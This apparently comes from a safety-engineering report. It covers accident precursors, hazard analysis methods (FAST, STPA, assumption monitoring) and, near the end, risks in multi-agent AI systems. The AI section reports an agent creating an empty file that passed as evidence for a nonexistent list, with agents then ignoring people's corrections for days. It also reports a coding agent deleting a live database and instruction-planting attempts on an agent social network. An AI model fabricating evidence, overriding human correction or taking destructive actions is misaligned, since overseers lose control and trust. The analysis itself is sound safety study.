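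Several faults and conditions still had to coincide that night. It was dark, and one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. Poor radio reception kept the helicopter crew from hearing the word "circling", which would have let them know that the jet was heading for a different runway from the others. A crew member then pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, blocking an instruction to pass behind the jet. Altimeter errors within the permitted tolerance contributed to the helicopter flying too high. The jet was landing on runway 33, which took only about 7 percent of arrivals when traffic landed towards the north.

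The collision is a strong case for the ignored-warning account. Nobody could have predicted that exact sequence, but the controllers had seen that the route left too little room for ordinary errors. The NTSB likewise concluded that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters and neither analysed them sufficiently nor acted in time. An analyst who described only the final minutes would miss these warnings and might call the collision an emergent accident.

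### Hindsight and false alarms

Homendy called the crash "100% preventable" and told the NTSB's final meeting, "For years, no one listened," Skores and Muntean reported for CNN. Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011) are wary of such judgements in *The Complexity of Failure*. They question the common assumptions that someone could have foreseen the harm and that investigators can establish the one true story of an accident.

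Psychologists have good evidence that knowing how an event turned out makes that outcome seem more predictable. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 percent. Those told that the British had won gave it about 57 percent, even though the question was how likely it had seemed beforehand. An investigator who knows that two aircraft collided will similarly find it hard to read an old report of a close call as its first readers did.

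Studies of disasters also have a selection problem. Turner's 84 reports all concerned accidents or disasters, because governments don't hold inquiries when nothing goes wrong. The reports can show how often warnings come before a disaster, but not how often similar warnings occur without one. The Washington figures have the same weakness. Airports were difficult to compare because there was no standard measure of how close is too close, and 15,214 encounters may or may not be unusual for a city with heavy helicopter traffic.

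Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when accidents are rare. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 combinations of faults on record, and 1 in 1,000 would lead to an accident if nobody intervened. A test catches 90 percent of the dangerous combinations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Number | Flagged by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous combinations | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless combinations | 99,900 | 4,995 |

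There are about 55 false alarms for each true one, so a manager who dismisses any given alarm will be right 98 percent of the time. After an accident, investigators will find the true alarm in the files and ask why the manager ignored it. Collecting more reports can make the ratio worse. If better reporting doubles the number of alarms by adding only harmless combinations, there will be about 111 false alarms for each true one.

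Frequent false alarms can wear people down even at much lower ratios of false alarms to real ones. Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87 percent of alerts from the software that warns American controllers of possible collisions were a nuisance, or about four to seven for each useful alert. The researchers warned that high nuisance rates could make controllers respond poorly to critical alerts. In the half-hour before the Washington collision, the alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions.

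The false-alarm argument explains why people dismiss warnings, but it does not always justify dismissing them. In the invented example, a manager who checks every alarm will make 56 or 57 checks for each dangerous combination found. If a check costs £1,000, finding one dangerous combination costs about £56,500, which is a low price for preventing an air crash but far too much for preventing a sprained ankle.

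The argument is weaker still when many warnings concern the same place. The 85 closest encounters near Washington amounted to about 26 a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision, the airport could expect a collision about every 38 years, or about every four years if the chance was 1 in 100. Nobody knew the true probability, but even the lower one is unacceptable for a single airport. The FAA also did not have to investigate thousands of encounters separately, because moving one route would have dealt with many of them.

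### Why the remedies differ

One way to choose between the two accounts is to ask whether anyone had described the accident, or the weakness behind it, before it happened. Controllers at Washington had asked for the route to be moved, and engineers at Thiokol had advised against launching in the cold. In both cases, someone needed the authority to act on the warning, or at least a duty to answer it. The NTSB's proposals after the collision include a public database of close encounters, objectively defined, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. These should help when evidence exists but is scattered or easy to dismiss.

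They would have helped much less with the Iberian blackout. Investigators have not pointed to a rejected proposal describing how disconnecting generators would drive up the voltage across the country, so a more attentive manager would have had none to accept. Spain needed simulations that could reveal the interaction, and automatic voltage control that would work whether or not anyone had foreseen it. Three Mile Island and Hixon needed both kinds of remedy, because a few people understood the interaction but the operators or drivers who had to deal with it did not.

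Misjudging whether a disaster came from a new hazard or ignored warnings can waste money and leave the danger in place. If the FAA had treated the Washington collision as an unforeseeable coincidence, it might have bought another system for detecting risk, even though it wasn't using the results from several it already had. If Spain's grid operator treated the blackout purely as the result of ignored warnings, it could collect more reports of voltage swings and still have no equipment fast enough to stop the next cascade.

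Some remedies work whether a hazard is new or people ignored warnings about it. In March 2025 the FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. Pilots no longer have to rely on accurate altimeters, clear radio messages and good eyesight to avoid a collision there, and the FAA did not have to work out every way those could fail together.

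## Methods that look for hazards before they exist

Two methods are meant to find the hazards of a change before anyone makes it. At that stage there is no record of close calls like the one the FAA had when it removed the helicopter route beside Reagan National Airport. The Future Aviation Safety Team starts with everything else likely to change at the same time. Nancy Leveson, who treats accidents as failures of control, starts with the people and devices that control a system and asks how each could do harm.

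### The Future Aviation Safety Team's ten steps

The team treats future hazards as undesirable consequences of changes. Its founders set out this principle in JSSI's *Future Hazards Working Group Report* (2000), written for a European aviation safety initiative. They reasoned that nobody has data on a change at the moment it happens. They listed 145 "areas of change", which are developments that could affect safety, from cockpit automation to political instability. They described each one without naming the hazards it might cause.

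The method has ten steps:

1. Someone proposes a change to aviation and accepts responsibility for its consequences. The team calls this person or organisation the customer.
2. The customer sets the scope, schedule and budget of the study.
3. The customer and the team recruit a small group of experts.
4. The customer describes the proposed future in detail, preferably as a short story about a flight or a working day.
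5. The experts list the hazards of the proposal itself (optional).
6. They pick the areas of change that could affect it.
7. They look for hazards created by interactions among those changes and the proposal.
8. They ask how the changes would weaken the proposed safeguards (optional).
9. They make recommendations and choose watch items.
10. They report to the customer and to the team.

Up to step 5, the method is ordinary safety engineering, as the Future Aviation Safety Team acknowledges in its handbook. The new part starts with the list of changes, which forces a group studying a cockpit display, for example, to think about maintenance staff and airline finances.

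In step 7, the experts consider the chosen areas one at a time and in combination. They ask whether they can think of any new hazards, whether they should reword any existing ones, and whether any hazard has become more likely or more severe. The handbook treats overlaps and gaps between changes as the most likely source of hazards that narrower methods miss. If there is time, the experts also review the areas they set aside in step 6, in case one of them contributes to a rare disaster.

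Step 8 repeats the exercise for safeguards. The experts ask whether the changes call for new safeguards, whether one safeguard affects several hazards (perhaps making some of them worse), and how its cost and effectiveness will change. The handbook makes this step optional because safeguards are normally the responsibility of the customer or the regulator. This is a weakness, because a customer who skips the step gets a list of new hazards but no check on whether the existing safeguards will still work, which is the subject of the fourth premise of the argument about combinations.

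A watch item, chosen in step 9, is an observable sign that a foreseen future and its hazards are developing. It can be a technology, a regulation or a shift in public expectations, and it can come from outside aviation. In 2016, for example, Smith and colleagues suggested watching how insurers and carmakers settled liability for self-driving cars, because aircraft makers might face the same problem later.

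The handbook also offers a formula for ranking the recommendations:

value = importance of the hazard × power of the remedy × confidence that it will work

Importance runs from 0 to 1, and the other two scores run from 0 to 6. A dependable remedy for a modest hazard might score 0.3 × 6 × 6 = 10.8, while an uncertain remedy for the most serious hazard might score 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. The formula therefore favours problems that engineers already know how to fix. This makes sense when the budget is limited, but it can push the most novel hazards, which the method is meant to find, to the bottom of the list.

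### A worked example over the ocean

The handbook's example involves wake turbulence, the spinning, slowly sinking air that an aircraft leaves behind. The version here keeps the idea and adds invented numbers.

The future operation is a busier one-way route across an ocean. One area of change is reduced separation, so that aircraft fly 1,000 feet above one another instead of 2,000. The other is satellite navigation, which keeps aircraft within a strip 600 feet wide, whereas older equipment scattered them across 12,000 feet. Suppose that a wake fades after sinking a little over 1,000 feet, and that it is dangerous to an aircraft passing within 200 feet of the track of the one above. If aircraft are spread evenly across the strip, the chance that the lower of two aircraft meets the wake is:

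| | Tracks scattered across 12,000 feet | Tracks within 600 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet apart vertically | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 feet apart vertically | 3% | 56% |

Better navigation does no harm by itself, and reduced separation does only a little, but together they put more than half of these aircraft into a wake. A group that assessed the two projects separately could approve both.

The handbook suggests staggering the aircraft sideways. Suppose each crew chooses at random among the centre line and the tracks one and two nautical miles to its right. Two aircraft then share a track a third of the time, so the chance of meeting the wake falls from 56 percent to 19 percent.

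In step 8, the team considers what could undo this safeguard. One possibility is growing reliance on cockpit automation, which is also on the team's list. Suppose new flight computers offer the centre line by default, 80 percent of crews accept it, and the rest split evenly between the other tracks. Two aircraft would then share a track 66 percent of the time, and the chance of meeting the wake would rise back to 37 percent, even with no equipment failure and every crew obeying the rules. Wind can have a similar effect. If a wake takes three minutes to sink 1,000 feet, a 20-knot crosswind moves it one nautical mile in that time, onto the neighbouring track.

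The handbook's watch item for the original hazard is any sign that airlines intend to adopt satellite navigation. For the safeguard, it could be a manufacturer's announcement of a flight computer with a centre-line default. A watch item has to appear early enough for regulators to act on it. If they need two years to change a rule and airlines can install new software in six months, the announcement comes too late, and the experts should look for an earlier sign, such as a draft technical standard.

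### The team's test against ten years of accidents

The team has tried to check whether its list anticipated real accidents. Three of its members took 247 fatal accidents to commercial aircraft between 2004 and 2014 and assigned up to three areas of change to each. They found at least one relevant area for 178 accidents, or 72 percent. Of the 120 areas on the list, 43 (36 percent) matched at least one accident. Five areas accounted for most of the matches:

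| Area of change | Accidents |
|---|---|
| Social, economic and political crises | 48 |
| Low-cost airlines | 44 |
| Small operators of ageing aircraft | 42 |
| Reliance on automation | 40 |
| Growth in cargo flights | 39 |

These descriptions are broad enough to fit many flights that landed safely. If five descriptions each independently fitted a fifth of all flights, 67 percent of flights would match at least one. The team did not examine any uneventful flights, so it cannot tell how far 72 percent exceeds the rate among those flights.

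Other comparisons exist for some areas. *Transformational Phenomena as Predictors of Aircraft Accidents* (Smith, den Hertog and Roelen, 2016), the conference version of the test, cites a study that found large cargo aircraft in North America had almost five times as many accidents per flight as passenger aircraft. It also reports that passengers on airlines from the 30 poorest countries and territories died at 57 times the rate of those on airlines from the 30 richest. These differences suggest that several of the matches reflect real dangers. But people had already learned from past accidents about the dangers of cargo flights and of airlines from poor countries, so historic search would have found both without a list of future changes.

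The meaning of an area could also be stretched to fit an accident. The 44 "low-cost" accidents involved small companies with 3 to 15 aircraft and excluded the large budget carriers. But the Future Aviation Safety Team's catalogue entry, *Operation of low-cost airlines*, is about those large carriers' business model and describes budget airlines as "arguably safer" than many traditional ones. Someone who read it before the accidents would probably not have looked for danger at a company with five old aircraft. The people who matched accidents to areas knew how each flight had ended and had helped write the catalogue.

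It is also unclear which list they used. The paper describes the areas as identified in 2004, but it calculates the 36 percent from the 120 areas on the list in 2016. The *Areas of Change list* kept by NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory that hosts the catalogue, includes the Internet of Things and 3D-printed aircraft parts, which are unlikely to date from 2004. The Future Aviation Safety Team's *Socio-economic and political crises affecting aviation*, the entry for the most frequently matched area, discusses government austerity and cites a 2012 conference. An earlier version may have existed, since the founders' definition of the "environment" category already mentioned political instability. But readers can't judge whether the list predicted the accidents without knowing what it contained before they happened.

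A ranking from 2001 offers a fairer test, because the team can't have revised it since. That year an expert panel compared the areas in pairs and agreed on a top 20, which appears in the Future Aviation Safety Team's *Generic Session #2* (2009). Reliance on flight deck automation came first. Of the nine areas that later matched the most accidents, automation is the only one clearly in the top 20. Two others, ageing aircraft and shortages of maintenance staff, partly overlap with entries there, while crises, low-cost airlines and cargo are absent. Even if the two partial overlaps count as matches, the ranking did only somewhat better than chance, since a random draw of 20 of the original 145 areas would include at least three of any given nine 11 percent of the time.

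The team's best result is still its work on automation, where it gave a specific warning about something that later happened. In 2004 the team surveyed more than 190 pilots, with an average of 10,000 flying hours, and concluded that pilots would lose practice in flying by hand and that stress would rise quickly when they did not understand what the automation was doing. Between 2009 and 2014, automation surprised the crews in five well-known fatal accidents, including the loss of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. The warning was not entirely original, because an FAA team had published a long report on pilots' confusion with automated cockpits in 1996.

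The paper concludes that the changes were "directly implicated" in most of the accidents, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. According to its method section, an association "does not necessarily mean that the change caused or contributed to the accident". The catalogue entry on crises cites the test but omits this caveat, and describes 19.4 percent of accidents as "directly linked" to crises.

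The test also doesn't examine the team's central idea that changes do harm in combination. The nine most common areas alone account for 266 matches across 178 accidents, so many accidents must have matched two or three areas. The team could have checked whether particular pairs occurred together more often than expected from their separate frequencies, but it published only the totals for single areas.

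A better test would require few resources. The team could publish a dated, ranked list of areas with a few named combinations, then wait ten years. People outside the team would then judge which areas fitted each of a mixture of accidents and uneventful flights, without being told which were which. If the areas fitted the accidents much more often than the uneventful flights, that would show the list had predictive value.

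### Leveson's hazard analysis

The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, explains her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The owner of the hypothetical flats could use it to analyse the plan to connect each carbon monoxide alarm to the kitchen fan.

First, the owner names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is a tenant's death and the hazard is boiler exhaust in an occupied room.

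Second, the owner draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. The alarm measures the gas and controls the fan. The tenant controls the boiler and the window vents. The alarm receives no feedback about whether the vents are open.

Third, the owner takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways:

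| How a command can be unsafe | Example for "start the fan" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Gas builds up and the fan stays off |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The fan starts while the vents are taped and the boiler is running |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The fan starts after the tenant has lost consciousness |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The fan stops when the alarm does, while gas is still leaking |

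Fourth, the owner works out how each unsafe command could arise. The alarm would start the fan when the vents are taped over because it has no information about the vents and its designer assumed they were open. The owner can then add a sensor, remove the connection, or fit vents that tenants can't tape over.

The second row of the table describes the third flat from the earlier example, where no part is broken. An engineer building a fault tree starts with gas in the room and works backwards through failures that could put it there, such as a blocked flue. An engineer doing failure-mode analysis asks what happens if each part fails. Either analysis could include air coming down a sound flue, but neither procedure leads the engineer to consider a fan that is working as designed. STPA does, because the analyst has to say when each command would be dangerous.

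STPA makes it harder to overlook a question, which helps when the relevant knowledge exists somewhere in the organisation, but it can't supply physics that nobody doing the analysis knows. An owner who has never heard that a fan can pull exhaust down a flue may still write "never" in the second row.

### What STPA finds that other methods miss

Most comparisons favour STPA, but many come from people who developed it. Leveson, Thomas and Japanese colleagues applied it to an unmanned cargo craft that Japan's space agency sends to the International Space Station. They identified all the causes listed in the agency's fault trees and additional ones, several involving coordination between the astronauts and ground controllers. By Leveson's account, a two-person study of the American missile defence system found so many ways to launch an interceptor by accident that the government spent six months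 fixing them before going ahead.

The most impressive comparison, also by her account, is a 2013 study by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body. Specialists applied different methods to the same nuclear plant control system without knowing that it had already caused an incident, and only those using STPA found the scenario that had occurred. This design avoids the hindsight that spoils many studies of accidents. But the study covers only one incident, which the STPA specialists may have found by luck or because they were unusually good.

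Researchers outside Leveson's group have had mixed results with STPA. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, at the University of Stuttgart, had 21 students analyse three systems, including a train door controller and anti-lock brakes. Students using STPA identified more of the software's safety requirements than those using fault trees or failure-mode analysis, but took longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues later compared STPA with failure-mode analysis on a car's collision avoidance system and concluded that the two gave similar results.

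STPA probably adds most where software and people exchange many commands, as on a spacecraft, and least where the main danger is that parts wear out. The number of scenarios a method produces is a poor measure of its success. If STPA produces 200 scenarios and failure-mode analysis produces 120, the extra 80 might include the next accident, or they might repeat the others in different words. Researchers could find out only by following the system for years, which they seldom do.

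STPA gives no probabilities either. Leveson regards this as an advantage because she thinks engineers cannot assign a meaningful probability to a software design error or a new interaction. But a manager with 200 scenarios and money to fix 20 still has to choose which ones to fix. In *Total aviation system safety assessment methodology*, Magny, Roelen and colleagues (2013) faced a similar gap in the Future Aviation Safety Team's method and recommended using it with a quantitative causal model of air accidents. This lets analysts prioritize familiar accident sequences, but the model won't include a new hazard until someone adds it.

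### Monitoring the assumptions behind safety

In 2015 Leveson proposed a way to keep such an analysis useful after the system goes into service. She argues that companies should monitor the assumptions on which their safety depends, because an assumption can become false long before anyone is hurt. Most companies instead monitor outcomes, such as injuries or leaks. Her proposal adapts a technique that RAND, an American research institute, developed for military planning.

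As engineers design a safeguard, they record each assumption and then plan shaping actions, hedging actions and signposts for it. Shaping actions help to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions limit the harm if it turns out to be false. Signposts are events, chosen in advance, after which somebody must check the assumption again.

On the ocean route, the stagger assumes that crews spread themselves evenly over three tracks. As a shaping action, the flight computer could choose the track at random. A hedging action would be a plan to return to 2,000 feet of separation. The signpost would be any new version of the flight computer's software. Controllers could also measure the share of aircraft on the centre line from routine position reports. As that share grows, the chance of meeting a wake changes like this:

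| Share on the centre line | Chance of meeting the wake |
|---|---|
| 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 100% | 56% |

An alarm set at 50 percent would go off while the safeguard still had nearly all its effect. Counting accidents or upsets would reveal the problem much later.

A watch item helps people detect that a future they imagined is arriving, whereas an assumption check shows when their own reasoning about safety no longer holds, whatever the reason. The assumption check is therefore better suited to changes that nobody imagined. For example, controllers would notice aircraft bunching on the centre line whether the cause was new software, a fuel-saving campaign or a misprinted manual.

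The proposal only covers assumptions that someone has written down, and the most dangerous ones may seem too obvious to record. It also needs a person with the authority to act. Boeing had explicitly stated its assumption about how quickly pilots would deal with an unwanted stabiliser movement, and a test pilot had contradicted it six years before the first 737 MAX crash. A signpost requiring engineers to reopen the hazard rating after such a test might have helped, but only if the company had treated it as binding.

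### Cost, experts and the number of combinations

The suggested timetable for the Future Aviation Safety Team's method requires about 20 days of meetings over three to six months if the customer takes both optional steps. With eight to ten experts, that is 160 to 200 working days of expert time. This is trivial for a new airliner project but a lot for a small company, and small companies may be the operators that most need help.

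A list of 120 areas contains 7,140 pairs and 280,840 triples, too many for the experts to examine in one meeting. If they spent four eight-hour days on pairs alone, they would have 16 seconds for each. The founders ran into this problem in 2000. They drew up a matrix of about 115 changes against 11 broad categories, more than 1,200 cells, and marked a cell if any member thought the change could affect that category. The matrix is manageable, but it doesn't show which two changes interact.

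Step 6 solves the problem by discarding most areas first. With 15 left, there are 105 pairs and about 18 minutes for each. But a dangerous pair remains only if the experts keep both areas. If they have a 70 percent chance of keeping each area that matters, and the choices are independent, they will keep both members of a dangerous pair 49 percent of the time and all three members of a dangerous triple 34 percent of the time. Interactions are hardest to find when each change looks irrelevant by itself, as the taped vents and the noisy fan did. The handbook warns experts not to dismiss a maintenance issue because they are studying pilots, but Step 6 still requires them to discard most areas.

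STPA starts with fewer combinations because it examines commands instead of pairing everything with everything, but the combinations still multiply. A system with 12 commands, four ways for each to be unsafe and five yes-or-no conditions in its surroundings has 12 × 4 × 2⁵ = 1,536 cases. Software can list these and remove the impossible ones, but a person must judge the rest.

Both methods therefore depend on who takes part. The 2001 panel that ranked the areas of change included regulators, aircraft makers, airlines and researchers, nearly all from Europe and North America. Some of the team's members were practising pilots, but the representatives nominated by the European pilots' association never took part. Nor did any African airline or African national regulator. When the team later matched accidents to areas of change, crises matched the most, with 48, and the vast majority of those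 involved African operators. Different experts might well have ranked crises higher.

According to the handbook, enlarging a panel does not help, because people in big groups forget their ideas while they wait to speak, and about half say nothing. It cites research suggesting that three to six experts may work best, although its own limit is eight to ten. Several small groups working separately would probably find more hazards than one large group, and the overlap between their lists would give some idea of how many hazards they had all missed.

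American aviation has a standing group for this work, the Aviation Team Looking Ahead at Safety, in which government and industry assess changes expected fairly soon. This work matters most for the very novel changes that the National Academies committee considered in 2024, because the FAA can't rely on its large collections of operating data to assess them in advance and has to use structured judgement instead. Nobody has yet measured how good that judgement is. A regulator would need forecasts recorded in advance and later checked, including forecasts of hazards that never appeared, to know whether to spend extra money on foresight or on more inspectors.

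### Protection against hazards nobody has named

Every method described so far produces a list of hazards, and that list will be incomplete. Engineers can still protect against unlisted hazards by leaving spare capacity, slowing the spread of failures and making it possible to stop the system.

Slack is spare room, time or capacity. In the ocean-route example, aircraft 2,000 feet apart never meet a wake, however precisely they fly and whatever track they choose. The spacing would protect them even if no one had heard of wake turbulence, and it also helps against faulty altimeters and pilots who misread a clearance. But it halves the number of aircraft that can use the same band of altitude.

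Slower coupling gives people or automatic controls time to respond. Spain's controllers did not have that time in 2025. Designers can slow a disturbance by adding buffers or by limiting how much one device may change at once, as AWS is doing with the automatic removal of servers. They can also automate the response to make it faster, though this adds connections that may fail in new ways.

The ability to shut a system down limits how often an unknown hazard can do harm. Suppose a company installs a new controller in 10,000 buildings, and the controller has a hidden flaw that causes one accident per 1,000 building-years. The company can expect ten accidents a year. If it needs three months after the first accident to find the cause and switch the controllers off, it can expect 2.5 more accidents in that time. If it can switch them all off within a week, before anyone understands the cause,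 it can expect about 0.2 more.

A small trial is less reliable than people may assume. If the company had installed only 500 controllers in the first year, there would have been a 61 percent chance of no accident, and it would probably have then installed the rest. Even a flaw twice as likely to cause accidents would have had a 37 percent chance of causing none. The trial would reveal more if people also looked for milder signs, such as tenants' headaches.

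Stopping has to leave the system in a safe state. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down within seconds, but part of its core still melted because the fuel kept producing heat. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a hospital that switches off its computers still has patients to treat. Designers therefore need to work out what must keep running after a stop, and test that it does. People also need permission to stop when they can't explain what is wrong. An aircraft carrier's crew has that permission, but a manager who would have to justify a day's lost production may wait for proof.

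General protections are weakest against harm that is immediate or that nobody can see. An hour of slack does not help against an explosion, and people will not stop a process that is slowly poisoning them if they have no symptoms. General protections also can't replace a specific safeguard where one exists. An airline that knows about wakes can stagger its aircraft and keep the extra capacity, whereas one that relies on spacing alone has to give up half of it.

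Slack also tends to disappear because it looks like waste until something goes wrong. For example, when vertical separation between aircraft was reduced, better altimeters had removed the known reason for the extra 1,000 feet, and airlines wanted the space. That may well have been the right decision. But if the only recorded reasons for a margin are hazards that people could name, anyone who deals with those hazards has a complete argument for removing it. Engineers who want a margin to cover unknown hazards as well should record that purpose and estimate how much of the margin serves it, so that anyone who proposes to use it up has to justify doing so.

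## Precursors and combined hazards in AI systems

Most recent AI services run on large language models, which generate text or computer code from written instructions. An AI agent is such a model with added software that lets it act, for example by editing files or placing orders, and choose its next step based on the result. Agents make many small mistakes, and identifying which ones are accident precursors is harder than it is for a reactor.

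### What would count as a precursor

Nuclear analysts can score the risk from a broken generator because they agree on the accident they want to prevent, core damage, and have a model that connects the generator to it. Reactor designs also change slowly enough for old failure rates to stay useful. AI in general has no agreed accident to prevent, no such model and no stable design. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice and an agent that deletes a database may lead to different accidents, and nobody has established an agreed sequence of events for either. The narrow definition of a precursor would therefore exclude almost every AI fault, and the broad one would include almost every wrong answer.

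*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why the missing model is hard to build. An engineer can model a power grid by finding failure rates for its generators, lines and breakers and combining them. A neural network can't be divided into parts with separate failure rates, and its behaviour can change whenever the developer retrains it. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. This slightly overstates the difficulty for AI systems that change only when a new version is released, but frequent releases still make them hard to model.

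Each new version also restarts the count of error-free tasks for the rule of three. A company that checks 50 of its agent's tasks a day and gets a new model every two months can therefore never exclude error rates below about one in 1,000. It can check more tasks and, unlike a reactor operator, run thousands of artificial tests overnight, but those tests cover only situations that somebody thought of.

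A company can still score precursors for one narrow job. For example, an insurer might use one agent to assess claims and another to check the assessments, and define an accident as paying a large claim it should have refused. If the checking agent misses 10 percent of wrong approvals and the staff miss 20 percent of those that get past it, a wrong approval has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 chance of becoming an accident. The insurer could rank its faults this way, but the scores would mean little to a hospital or a bank.

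The public record of AI failures is also thin. The main AI incident databases pick up harms only once they are public, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The best-known cases are therefore dramatic ones, such as when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. No database gathers the subtler failures that companies find and fix internally, whereas US law requires nuclear reactor operators to report many such failures.

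### One model behind many services

Even if an insurer buys its two agents from different companies, both may run on the same underlying model. The model is then a common cause, because a blind spot in it affects both the assessment and the check.

Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, since two models that picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree a third of the time.

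The 60 percent figure covers only the questions that both models get wrong, so it does not mean that a second model repeats 60 percent of the first one's mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 percent of questions, and a company accepts any answer on which they agree. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 1 percent of questions, and the company accepts a wrong answer on 0.6 percent. If half of each model's errors fall on questions the other also gets wrong, both are wrong on 5 percent, and the company accepts a wrong answer on 3 percent.

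That overlap corresponds to β in the beta-factor model, and a company can measure it by giving both models the same questions with known answers. It matters to the insurer because the chance that a wrong approval becomes an accident rises from 0.02 to 0.1 if the checking agent misses half of the assessing agent's mistakes instead of a tenth.

An insurer can choose a different model for its own checks, but it usually can't find out which models its suppliers and customers use. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has to disclose this unless a shared agreement requires it. A whole industry could therefore depend on one model without any company deciding that it should.

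Agents can also cause harm together even when none of them makes a mistake. In an example from the Australian report, many people use agents to shop for insurance or energy. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large share of customers switch to it within moments. The seller raises its price to cope, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which does the same. Two older cases suggest that this can happen. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off American share prices. At German petrol stations, margins rose by roughly 36 percent in markets where two or three sellers had adopted pricing software, although the programs could not communicate directly. Neither case involved language models, so they are evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that today's agents often produce it.

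### Agents that act on one another's output

When one agent's output becomes another's input, an early mistake can affect many later steps. Barrak, whose work the Australian report cites, studied a system in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

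When AI agents work in sequence, the rate at which they correct earlier errors matters more than the number of agents. Suppose each of five agents introduces an error in 2 percent of tasks. If each later agent corrects 10 percent of the errors that reach it, about 8 percent of tasks end with an error. If each corrects 80 percent, about 2.5 percent do, close to the 2 percent for a single agent.

The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies shared files and a group chat, gives an example of a mistake that grew. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a name that made it look like an export of the list, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed.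 They spent four days searching, more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them there was no list, until a person stopped the search.

Language models are known to invent facts, an empty file is harmless, and shared storage is normally useful. The problem came from the combination of all three, which fits the third premise of the argument about combinations. The agents already ran on models from different companies, which shows that this obvious safeguard has limits. The only harm was wasted time, though, and people noticed the problem long before they managed to end it. A false entry in a hospital's records could spread in the same way without anyone noticing.

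### Links between organisations

Many of these errors come from loosely worded messages, so Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. If the request is passed on as free text, the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with empty fields would stop the booking until someone supplied the details.

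The same safeguard fails in another of their examples. A buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent a complete form ordering 18 units of coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. Every field has a valid entry and both agents follow their instructions. The form prevents missing information, but it doesn't ensure that both companies interpret the entries the same way.

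Mistakes are also harder to undo once they involve another company. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who lowers an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The AWS outage similarly involved a check that was out of date by the time it mattered. Amazon's engineers could repair their own records, but this buyer has to ask the seller to reverse the deal, and the seller may already have shipped the goods.

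On the open internet, agents also meet deliberate attempts to mislead them. Researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents in posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count doesn't measure how many worked. Other researchers found only about 17,000 people behind the site's 1.5 million agents. An agent that judged a claim by how many other agents endorsed it could be counting the same few owners repeatedly.

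The Australian report suggests that little of this is happening in ordinary business yet. Its consultations with a selection of companies in mid-2026 found that few deliberately connect their agents. A typical customer service system passes each request to one specialist agent, with only one active at a time. The main exceptions were coding tools that divide work among several agents, and office agents that encounter each other in shared documents and calendars. Most of the evidence on larger combinations therefore comes from simulations, experiments and analogies, which can show that a mechanism is possible but not how often it will cause harm.

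A company may acquire links to other AI agents without choosing them. If it builds a service agent for human customers and those customers start sending agents of their own, its tests no longer match its business. The share of customers that are agents would make a good signpost, in the terms of Leveson's proposal for monitoring assumptions. It would be difficult to measure, because an agent can use the interface meant for humans without identifying itself.

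Testing each agent separately won't reveal these problems. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the whole system in a test environment and deliberately introducing faults, such as late replies and contradictory results. This is expensive because each added agent multiplies the number of possible situations, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. It is even harder when half the agents belong to another company. Delays before large transactions and automatic limits on how fast agents can act are cruder safeguards, but they work even when nobody predicted the fault.

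### Two methods borrowed from safety engineering

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied Leveson's method to an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. He listed six kinds of loss, took 18 hazards from an existing threat model, and followed one of them, the leak of sensitive data, through the whole procedure. This produced four worked scenarios and a table of ways commands could be unsafe. In one scenario, staff see a leak but delay shutting the system down because the company wants the research finished. In another, a software bug makes a reset command ineffective and nothing confirms whether the reset happened, just as the valve light at Three Mile Island did not confirm whether the valve had closed.

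The analysis contains no probabilities. Its main evidence is that it identified causes missing from an earlier safety argument for the same system, but that argument was only a sketch and was not meant to be complete. A fairer test would have several teams analyze the system using different methods, as the Electric Power Research Institute did with its nuclear controls. Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the trial concerned service reliability, and the estimate relies on hindsight.

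He suggests that language models could do some of the work, since STPA breaks it into small, well-defined steps. This would make the method cheaper, but a model analysing a system built on that same model may overlook the hazards it creates. Anyone who tries this should compare the model's list of hazards with one that people drew up independently.

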